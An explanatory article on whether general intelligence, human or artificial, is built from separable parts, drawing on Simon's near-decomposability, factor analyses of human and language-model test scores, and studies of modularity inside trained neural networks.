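# The decomposability of general intelligence and the possibility of a singleton AI

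## What it means for an intelligence to have separable parts

General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of mental task, as people do. It is decomposable to the extent that it comes from parts that could exist and work separately. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how decomposable it is. Some expect a machine with general intelligence to be made of specialised parts, much as a hospital is made up of departments. Others expect a single undivided system to do as well or better. The answer matters for safety because engineers can inspect and replace separate parts more easily than they can take apart an undivided system. People also confuse this question with whether one AI could come to hold power over the entire world, partly because "singleton AI" can mean either an undivided system or one that holds such power.

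Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering and the study of organisations, where the same argument is decades older.

### General intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI, whether one system or many, that at least matches humans at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. This definition closely follows Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), which maps disagreements among people who study how to make AI systems do what their overseers intend. Their standard for each task is the ability of any human, which is much higher than that of an average one. They also note that an AGI need not be an agent, a system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal.

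Other writers set different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measure it with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality in levels, placing mastery of most human cognitive domains one level below mastery of all of them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this approach on the ground that human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way", and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

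This disagreement matters less for decomposability than one might expect, because all of these definitions describe what a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into broad abilities, such as speed on simple tasks, and many narrow ones, such as induction. The resulting test scores don't reveal the system's internal structure, since the same machinery may produce two scores or several pieces may combine to produce one. These abilities also need not belong to a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is general alone.

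### Components and interfaces

A component is a part that someone can remove, replace or test separately because it exchanges information with the rest of the system through a limited channel, called an interface. In an integrated system, the abilities share the same machinery, so nobody can remove one without affecting the others.

Karl Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, illustrated this contrast with two cargo trailers that do the same jobs, including keeping the weather off the cargo and cushioning it from the road. In the first trailer, each job is done by one part, with a box keeping the rain out and a set of springs cushioning the cargo. The second trailer has a slotted shell in two halves, and the strips of material between the slots act as leaf springs. Because the shell is also the suspension, a mechanic can't unbolt the suspension as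 they could on the first trailer.

Replacement depends on what Ulrich calls coupling. Two components are coupled if a change to one forces a change to the other before the product will work again. If the box grips the edge of the trailer's bed in a slot of exactly the right width, thickening the bed to carry heavier loads means making a new box too. Ulrich concedes that nearly everything is coupled to some extent, since heating one part by 1,000°C would affect its neighbours, so he counts only changes that somebody would want to make. Separability is therefore a matter of degree and relative to a purpose. Baldwin and Clark, in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, treat the freedom to replace an early, inferior part with a later, better one as a financial option and calculate its value.

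Testing a part on its own is more demanding, because the result is useful only if the part behaves the same way once it is back in place. Daniel Whitney (2005), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, found that digital circuits largely meet this condition and heavy machinery does not. Engineers can verify a logic element once, put it in a library and combine it with millions of others. The parts of a jet engine behave differently once they are connected, because heat and vibration at high power spread from one to the next. Whitney adds that tight limits on weight, space or energy lead designers to make each part do several jobs. The same may apply to AI, where tight limits on memory or running time give designers a similar reason to use one piece of machinery for several abilities.

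A system can show some of these signs and not others. A garage can replace a car's engine, although the car can't run without it. All three signs are hard to find from the outside in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) argues that these models bind perception, reasoning and decision-making into one opaque structure, so that a change of policy may require retraining. It proposes explicit "seams" at which engineers could constrain or recombine the pieces. An opaque model may still have separate parts, however. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports modular organisation inside models that were not designed to be modular.

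### Simon's near-decomposability

Herbert Simon gave the standard account of separability as a matter of degree in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He wanted to know why so many complex things, from cells to business firms, consist of parts within parts. He called a system nearly decomposable when interactions within each part are strong and interactions between parts are weak.

His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside. Walls that insulate well divide it into rooms, and partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, it has evened out within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

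The building can be represented as a matrix of numbers r_ij, where r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers all sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small value ε. In any system of this form, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and responds to them only in aggregate in the long run. This is why one thermometer per room is eventually enough to describe the building's temperature. The smaller ε is, the fewer systems qualify. Simon granted that such systems are "vanishingly few" among all thinkable systems, yet they are common in nature.

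To explain why, he told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger sub-assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the telephone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call:

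0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 43 chances in a million.

Hora needs only ten in a row:

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90.

Hora does have to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he loses only about five parts' worth of work to each call, while Tempus loses about a hundred. Multiplying these ratios together, Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. His arithmetic is rough, because it counts only five parts per attempt for Hora, when most of Hora's attempts run to the full ten. Counting every placement gives about 2.3 million per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio closer to 2,000. The difference doesn't affect the argument, and Simon warned biologists not to take the number seriously.

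The frequency of telephone calls matters more. If the chance of a call falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, Tempus needs about 1,050 placements per watch and Hora about 1,110. Tempus is now slightly ahead because Hora still has to make his 110 extra joins. Stable sub-assemblies reduce the work lost to interruptions, but they save work overall only if interruptions are frequent enough to outweigh the extra joins.

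### What the parable leaves open

Simon argues that, under frequent disturbance, complex things with stable intermediate forms get built and others mostly do not. His argument concerns how complex things form, so it does not show that they must stay separable afterwards. In the complex cells that make up all animals and plants, for example, the parts did not stay separable. These cells most likely began as a union of a bacterium with a host from another group of microbes, the archaea. As *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) recounts, the ancestors of both could live and reproduce on their own. After a transition of this kind, the former individuals can replicate only as parts of the whole, and *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) adds that natural selection then acts on the whole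 and no longer on the subunits individually.

Stable sub-assemblies may not be the only route to complexity. Stuart Kauffman's models of gene networks describe a way for complex systems to evolve without being built up through a decomposable hierarchy. Simon also acknowledged that hierarchies may seem abundant partly because people notice them more easily. If some important systems are complex without being hierarchical, people may fail to notice or understand them for that very reason. He thought his evolutionary explanation was at least half the truth, but conceded that it "may not be the whole truth".

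A neural network in training is not much like Tempus's watch, because each small adjustment leaves a network that still runs, and engineers save copies as they go. An interruption therefore loses little work, so training is closer to the workshop where the telephone hardly ever rings. The parable applies better to large software projects, in which many people work at once and each can break what the others have done.

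Building something quickly is also different from building it well. The economists Luigi Marengo and Giovanni Dosi (2003) modelled organisations that solve problems by trial and error. Nearly decomposable structures reached good solutions faster. But when the elements of a problem depended heavily on one another, a decentralised organisation was very unlikely ever to find the best solution, and selection cannot pick a solution that nobody has generated.

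### Task, machinery and control

People arguing about decomposability often conflate three things that could be divided: the task, the machinery that performs it, and the control over what gets done.

Another of Simon's examples shows that a task can be divided without dividing the agent that performs it. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and will need only about 500. In the same way, a single integrated AI can work through a long job piece by piece. Machinery can also be divided without dividing the task, as when several neural networks each answer the same question in full and their answers are combined by vote.

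Even a system's machinery can look divided in its design but not in the code that runs. David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two designs for a small program that produces an alphabetical index. The first design has one module for each processing step. In the second, each module hides one design decision from the others. If the programmers later decided not to keep all the text in main memory, they would have to change every module of the first design but only one of the second. Yet Parnas points out that the two programs might be identical once assembled, so modules that were separate for the people who wrote and maintained the code might not be separate when it ran. A diagram of an AI system's modules is therefore weak evidence about how the running system works.

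Control is about who decides. Simon noted that the word "hierarchy" usually suggests bosses and subordinates, but he deliberately used it for any system of parts within parts, including those where no part commands another. Groups of AI agents could be organized either way. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that form a group with a common purpose, as people do in a corporation, and agents that only respond to each other's prices, as traders do in a market. Both systems are made of separate parts, but only the market has nobody in charge.

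### Three claims about separable parts

With these distinctions in place, the dispute comes down to three claims.

- **Necessity:** general intelligence must have separable parts.
- **Possibility:** a single integrated system can be generally intelligent.
- **Competitiveness:** at equal cost, one of the two designs outperforms the other.

The first two claims contradict each other, so one integrated AGI would be enough to settle both. The necessity claim is interesting only if it concerns abilities such as memory, planning or reasoning, because almost any robot has separable physical parts, such as a camera. The possibility claim has an easy version, about what is logically possible, and a hard version, about machines with limited computing power. The easy version rests on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the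 action with the best expected result. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) classes AIXI as centralised and essentially monolithic, with one loop that ties perception, prediction, planning and action together and no need for specialised subsystems. General intelligence therefore does not logically require separable parts. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so it does not help with the hard version. A limited machine has to use its computing power efficiently, and separable parts might be the only workable way to do that.

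The claim about competitiveness matters most in practice, because developers who can build either design will tend to build the one that gives more for the money. Under the heading "Modularity over integration?", Cottier and Shah ask whether, in general and with resources held constant, "a collection of modular AI systems with distinct interfaces" is more competent than a single integrated system. Holding resources constant is harder than it sounds, because a fair comparison has to count the resources the collection uses to exchange messages among its members and whatever extra training the single system needs for its breadth.

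Their argument for modularity is specialisation, and they offer the human economy as a possible precedent. People can learn almost anything, yet nearly all of them specialise and almost nobody is self-sufficient. Their argument for integration is that a collection bears two burdens. It has to share information, and it faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another with different aims or different knowledge. They also report two arguments from experience for integration. End-to-end learning, in which engineers train a whole system on its final result without specifying what its inner parts should do, has been successful, and human minds seem to them more integrated than modular.

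None of this evidence is strong. Cottier and Shah point out that people may specialise only because their brains are limited in size, which weakens the economic precedent because an AI developer can relax that limit by buying more computers. The success of end-to-end learning shows the benefit of training one system as a whole, but not whether it helps to combine several such systems. The human precedent supports both sides, since each human mind is integrated, but people built modern science and industry by dividing the work among millions. Cottier and Shah also call the choice between generality and specialisation "almost equivalent" to the one between integration and modularity, but ten copies of one general model, each working on its own piece of a job, are modular without being specialised.

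Engineers and management scholars have debated the same choice for longer, and they mostly ask when each design is better. Ulrich held that no single architecture is best in all cases. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation*, describe a line of research on the conditions that favour modular designs, which are advocated most for very large systems with very many internal connections. Recent work on AI agents also reaches conditional conclusions. *NeuroMAS* (2026), which arranges language-model agents like the units of a neural network, derives an advantage for the modular design assuming that the task has a stable hierarchy of sub-tasks, and notes that the design may be less suitable when communication between the agents is brittle. There may be no answer that holds "in general", as Cottier and Shah's question requires.

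Cottier and Shah's map also shows why people outside engineering care about modularity. It places the question among others about the form that advanced AI will take. These include whether the first AGI will behave like one unified agent with open-ended goals, whether building such an agent brings advantages that other very capable systems lack, or whether AI will continue to consist of bounded services, as the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed. Another question is whether one AI that improves itself is more likely than many systems that together automate research. Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows on the map stand for soft evidence, not logical implications, so someone can expect an integrated system and still doubt that it will pursue goals of its own.

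### Two meanings of "singleton AI"

"Singleton AI" can mean one integrated system that does everything. It can also refer to a singleton in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

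Each can occur without the other because the first meaning concerns machinery and the second concerns control. Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Conversely, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) considers an AGI that is monolithic when it arrives and then has to operate in an economy with many other agents, institutions and people.

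| | Singleton | No singleton |
|---|---|---|
| **One integrated system** | A superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing can threaten it or thwart its plans | A monolithic AGI at work in an economy that it does not control |
| **Many separate systems** | A democratic world republic that no rival can challenge | A patchwork AGI whose agents trade with one another in a world of competing states |

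The lower left cell includes more cases than it seems to. For Bostrom, a singleton exists if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, or if a single self-enforcing moral code spreads everywhere and is prescriptive enough to coordinate all of society. On that reading, many separate AI systems with identical values could amount to a singleton even if none of them was in command.

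## Whether human and machine abilities come from one source or many

The human mind is the usual evidence that a single integrated system can be generally intelligent. One brain can learn to speak, repair an engine and prove a theorem, and Cottier and Shah listed the mind's apparent integration among the arguments for integrated AI. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether the mind is integrated. Some study how people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and others study what people can still do after damage to part of the brain. Researchers have recently begun to study correlations between language models' test scores too.

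### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, contributes to performance on all of them.

To estimate g, researchers give a set of tests to many people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. They then find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this sum, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. Estimates of g from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95,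 and g predicts how well people do at school and at work.

The dispute is about what produces these numbers. The simplest explanation is that a single feature of the brain, such as the speed of its neurons, might help with every test.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require one. Suppose that the mind has 100 independent elements, each stronger in some people than in others, and that each test draws on 50 of them at random. A person's score is the sum of those 50. Two tests then share 25 elements on average. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50, and the two tests have 25 in common, so their correlation is

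r = 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5.

In Thomson's model, the first component of ten tests that correlate at 0.5 with each other accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55% of the variance. This is well within the human range, even though no element is general. Agreement between different sets of tests doesn't rule out the model either. The average scores on two sets of twenty such tests would correlate at about 0.95, because each set draws on nearly the whole pool of elements.

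Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities start out independent, but each helps the others grow, as a larger vocabulary helps a child follow an arithmetic lesson. In a simplified version with two abilities, each settles at its own natural limit plus a fraction m of the other's level. If the two limits are independent and have equal variance, the abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). When m is 0.25, the correlation is about 0.47, again with no common cause.

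These explanations fit the same scores but differ on whether abilities can be separated. If g is a common cause, damage to it harms every ability. In Thomson's model, the mind has a hundred separate elements, but removing the 50 behind one test also removes, on average, half of those behind every other test, so no ability can be removed without damaging the others. Under mutualism, an adult's abilities might be entirely separate, and their scores would correlate only because of how the abilities developed.

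Correlations between abilities describe how people differ from one another, so they reveal little about how a single mind is structured. Expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and seats, so the quality of these parts correlates across cars, yet a mechanic can remove each part separately. A strong general factor is therefore weak evidence that a mind is integrated.

### The evidence for separate faculties

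The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known case for separate faculties in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that perception and the decoding of speech depend on modules, which work fast, handle one kind of input and can't use what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. But Fodor concluded that the central part of the mind, which does the reasoning, is not modular, because anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe. In his account, general intelligence uses information from the modules but is not made up of them.

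Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who study the mind as a product of evolution, went further and argued that reasoning also consists of many specialised devices, because natural selection favours solutions to particular problems. This view is known as massive modularity. They relied on a puzzle in which people must choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. Most people fail when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but most succeed when it concerns somebody taking a benefit without meeting the condition for it. The main objection is that people also learn chess and calculus, for which no device can have evolved. Fodor added that something has to assign problems to devices, and it can't be as specialised as the devices themselves.

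Brain damage is more direct evidence because it can remove an ability. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart but generally still able to recognise objects. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an online essay, also describes a much rarer condition in which people recognise faces but not objects. Together, the two conditions suggest that neither ability depends wholly on the other.

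However, these cases concern mature brains. According to the same essay, six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In people born blind, the visual cortex is used for other tasks, such as reading Braille. A fairly uniform learning system may therefore develop specialised regions through experience.

Brain imaging separates language from reasoning. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that regions which respond strongly to sentences respond little to arithmetic or logic. Some patients who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess. So most reasoning can't depend on the language regions. But imaging has also revealed a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task, and Krakauer mentions one theory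 that identifies g with a network of this sort. Scans alone can't settle whether human abilities come from one source or many, because they don't show which of the active regions could work without the others.

On this evidence, perception and language are more separable in people than reasoning is. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone has studied, and it has specialised parts, so it supports the case for integrated AI less than it first appears to. This doesn't show that a machine would need such parts.

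### One dominant factor in language models

The same statistics can be applied to AI by replacing people with language models and mental tests with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Zhu (2026) recounts in *One Capability or Many?* that early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. A year later, Ilić and Gignac reported one general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. This factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

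Most analyses from 2025 and 2026 also find one dominant factor, although they cover very different tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed thousands of open models on the parts of a single reasoning benchmark. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used ten popular benchmarks. Krakauer collected published scores for well-known models, and Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard that included simulated paid work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of tests, including video, a factory-building computer game, mathematics and code. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested models on tasks ranging from judging film reviews to answering legal questions.

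| Study | Models and tests | First factor | Later factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 72% of the variance the tests share | A second factor (16%), strongest on some harder tasks such as tracking shuffled objects |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance | None retained |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variance | Hard reasoning against routine execution (7%), not statistically confirmed |
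| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | 79% of all variance | None retained, though extra factors slightly improve some predictions |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half of all variance | Strength at agent tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics, borderline significant |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | No single dominant factor reported | Eight in all, including long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning |

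The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for keeping them. Zhu kept only factors larger than those that random data of the same shape would produce, which left one. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that each explained more variance than a single test would, until together they covered 85% of the variance. This left eight, which they say is not the only correct number.

How strong the general factor appears also depends on whether researchers analyse whole benchmarks or single questions. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed the individual problems in one programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, and found that the first component explained 16.5% of the variance. Averaging can turn a weak general factor into a strong one. If every pair of problems correlated at 0.165, the first component would explain about the same share of the variance, yet the average scores on two sets of fifty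 problems would correlate at about 0.91, because what is particular to each problem mostly cancels out in the average. The high percentages in the table come from such averages, so they overstate how alike the underlying tasks are.

### What the first factor measures

Much of the dominant factor seems to reflect general progress. If children aged five to fifteen took the same tests, almost all the scores would correlate, because older children are better at nearly everything. Release date plays a similar role to age for language models, and in Zhu's data it accounts for about half the variation in the first factor. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance. After a similar correction by Zhu, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 cases the true change could be anything from a small rise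 to a fall of 33 points. In both studies a single factor still dominates after the correction.

Kearns makes the stronger claim that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. A revised analysis that adds size and assumes scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows replaces the dominant factor with three, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But Kearns gets almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%) with the curve alone, so the curve, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the factor. When Zhu applied a comparable transformation to newer models, the first factor's share rose to 92%. The factor's apparent dominance can thus depend on how the scores are scaled, and the direction of the effect varies.

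The smaller factors are harder to interpret. After subtracting the general component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the general component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always sum to zero, and vary equally, have an average correlation of −1/4 whatever they measure. The trade-off therefore has little support, though the benchmarks may still form real groups, since competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

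Prediction is a better test of whether the later factors matter. Zhu held out each benchmark of paid or agentic work in turn and tried to predict it from the other eleven. A plain average explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and three factors raised this to 81%. The gain disappeared when Zhu used statistical methods based on decision trees instead. The scores probably have more than one dimension, but a single number explains most of their variance.

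Epoch AI offers two explanations for that one number. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, just as expensive cars tend to be good in many ways whether or not the quality of one part depends on another. Epoch AI counts its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. The component is highest for Anthropic's models. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and that investment didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

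We could tell the two worlds apart by testing models on something unusual that developers haven't prepared them for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this when they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. For ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on one of the three, a puzzle about patterns in a grid of pictures, had almost no correlation with the standard average (0.09).

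The researchers also had models search for tokens hidden in boxes, with a full record of past moves. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only images and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. A single general ability to keep track of boxes should not depend so much on the format. The study used only ten models and a few tests, so this is suggestive evidence that the general factor is less general than its name implies.

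### Compact intelligence or an archipelago of skills

Some researchers approach the question by asking what intelligence is. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that it means doing "more with less". In their view, an intelligent system has a few compact ideas and applies them by analogy across fields, as physicists use the inverse-square law for both gravity and electric charge. A vast collection of specialised calculators would not be intelligent by this standard. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that the standard would rule out most human thought. Kilov argues that people mostly rely on large stores of narrow skills, and that artificial general intelligence could be an "archipelago of experts" with no unifying principle.

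*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes a similar contrast in terms of algorithms. Under the compact hypothesis, one undivided method works efficiently across the problems that matter in the real world, so getting better at prediction in one domain helps in others. Under the ensemble hypothesis, only narrow methods are efficient, and a general intelligence selects, builds and combines them. The essay concludes that AI would improve much faster if the compact hypothesis were true, because a better algorithm would raise every ability at once.

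Kilov's evidence is that people are bad at transferring what they know. In a well-known experiment from 1980, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 participants found the solution when nobody told them that the story was relevant.

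Experts also have trouble applying their skills to slightly different tasks. Surgeons who are good at one operation are not necessarily good at closely related ones. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players found it hardest to adapt.

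The tumour experiment is weaker support than it looks, because most people could apply the story's idea to the problem once they knew that it was relevant. When the experimenters told participants to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one version, and 76% gave a full or partial solution in another. Kilov answers that people need knowledge of the field to notice that an idea is relevant. There is good evidence for that, but a single general mechanism would also need knowledge to work on.

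The studies of experts show what a skill is like after years of practice, but not what kind of learning system acquired it. A neurologist who is poor at diagnosing heart disease could have trained as a cardiologist instead. A shared learning system would explain both why expertise is narrow and why test scores correlate, since people who learn quickly would do well on many tests but would still have to learn each field separately. If intelligence were only a collection of separate abilities, the correlations would need another explanation, such as Thomson's theory that different tests draw on overlapping sets of elements.

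An archipelago also needs a way to handle problems that are new to all of its experts. People handle such problems by learning. The ensemble hypothesis allows for this, because a general intelligence may generate new narrow methods as it needs them. But a system that can do this in any field is itself a general mechanism, which makes the two hypotheses hard to tell apart. The main remaining difference is whether that mechanism solves problems directly or builds the narrow methods that solve them.

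Kilov's argument is more convincing as a claim about what should count as intelligence. If narrow human expertise counts, a machine made of narrow experts should too. This supports the idea that a collection of systems could be AGI, which a definition based on performance already allows. The argument gives no reason to think that a single integrated system couldn't also be AGI, or that the collection would be cheaper or better.

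The benchmark data don't clearly favour either view. If abilities were separate, scores should correlate strongly within each field and weakly between fields. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, a much smaller gap than separate abilities would suggest. But developers who improve every skill at once would produce the same pattern. A more decisive experiment would be to train a model further in one field and measure how much it improves in the others. Developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect enough improvement to carry over from other fields. Epoch AI points out, however, that they might buy the data even if it did.

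## Separate parts inside a single trained system

Researchers can also record every signal inside an AI model's neural network, switch off any piece of it and run the same question again, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations by units called neurons. Training sets the weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons. Nobody assigns functions to the neurons, so if a trained network has separate parts, either training produced them or a designer built in a boundary that remained after training.

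### End-to-end training

Until about 2012, engineers usually built image recognition systems as pipelines. One hand-written program found edges and corners, and another summarised them as a list of numbers. Only the last stage, which matched the list to a label such as "cat", learned from examples. Machine translation systems had separate stages for matching words, choosing phrases and putting them in order. Each stage was a full component because engineers could test and replace it.

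Each stage left out any information its designer didn't think the next stage would need, and it passed on its own mistakes. If each of five stages gets 95% of cases right and none can repair an earlier error, the pipeline gets only 0.95^5 ≈ 77% right.

In end-to-end training, engineers connect input to output through one network, measure the error L in its final answer, and adjust every weight w slightly to reduce that error:

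w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and the derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error L changes with the weight w. The rule has no term for edges, phrases or any other intermediate result.

Functions can therefore spread across any boundary that a designer has in mind. Suppose the designer expects the first half of a network to pass on an object's height and width. It could just as well pass on their sum and difference, as long as the second half undoes the mixing. If both halves are linear, with weights W₁ and W₂, then

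y = W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

for any invertible mixing M. The outputs are identical, so the error gives training no reason to prefer the tidy version. Real networks have non-linear steps that limit this freedom, but they don't force each function to stay where the designer expected it.

End-to-end training produced better results than earlier methods. In 2012 AlexNet, a network trained this way, missed the right label in its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images in a large contest, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. In 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based translation system with a single network and reported about 60% fewer errors on several language pairs. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah have since used this record to argue against Drexler's picture of AI as a set of bounded services.

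Boundaries drawn by hand have a poor record, but that doesn't mean every boundary works badly. AlexNet's designers split the network across two graphics processors because one didn't have enough memory, and let the halves exchange signals only at certain layers. In every training run, one half learned filters that mostly ignored colour and the other learned filters that mostly responded to it. The designers imposed the split, but the specialisation developed in training. *MoE Lens* (2026) cites AlexNet as an early case of branches that specialise.

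### Features that share neurons

A network may store distinct features, such as "this text is in French" or "a bracket is open", as directions, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. If each feature had its own neuron, a layer of 4,096 neurons would hold 4,096 features. The layer can hold many more as directions, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their typical overlap is about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, where 1 would mean that they were the same direction. This is called superposition, and it works well when most features are rarely active together, since features interfere a little when several are active at once.

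Superposition makes it hard to separate features cleanly, because removing one neuron slightly damages every feature that uses it. Researchers try to recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each entry in the list stands for one feature. This helps researchers describe the features, but the features still share neurons in the original network.

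### Measuring modularity

One way to look for parts is to treat the network as a graph. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. An algorithm then looks for groups of neurons with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them, like the rooms in Simon's building. A common score for such a grouping, Q, is the share of connection strength that falls inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. If two equal groups contain 90% of the strength and chance would give 50%, Q = 0.4.

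*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks typically divide more cleanly into groups of neurons than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled within each layer. However, *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) notes that modularity in a graph differs from modularity in engineering. A tightly connected group of neurons may perform several unrelated functions, and a weak connection may carry a decisive signal.

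Switching neurons off is a more direct test of what they do. For *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, researchers at MIT gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron. They used the results to select the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to each task.

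These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the alternative version of the problem, and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% within the same domain and by 2.5% in other domains. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the tasks' vocabulary.

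The experiment is good evidence that the models have specialised neurons, but weaker evidence that whole abilities are separate. Disabling the neurons for one social reasoning task lowered performance on other social tasks by only 7.9%, so most of that ability must have survived outside those neurons. The method can also miss shared neurons, because a neuron that is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero even if both sums depend on it.

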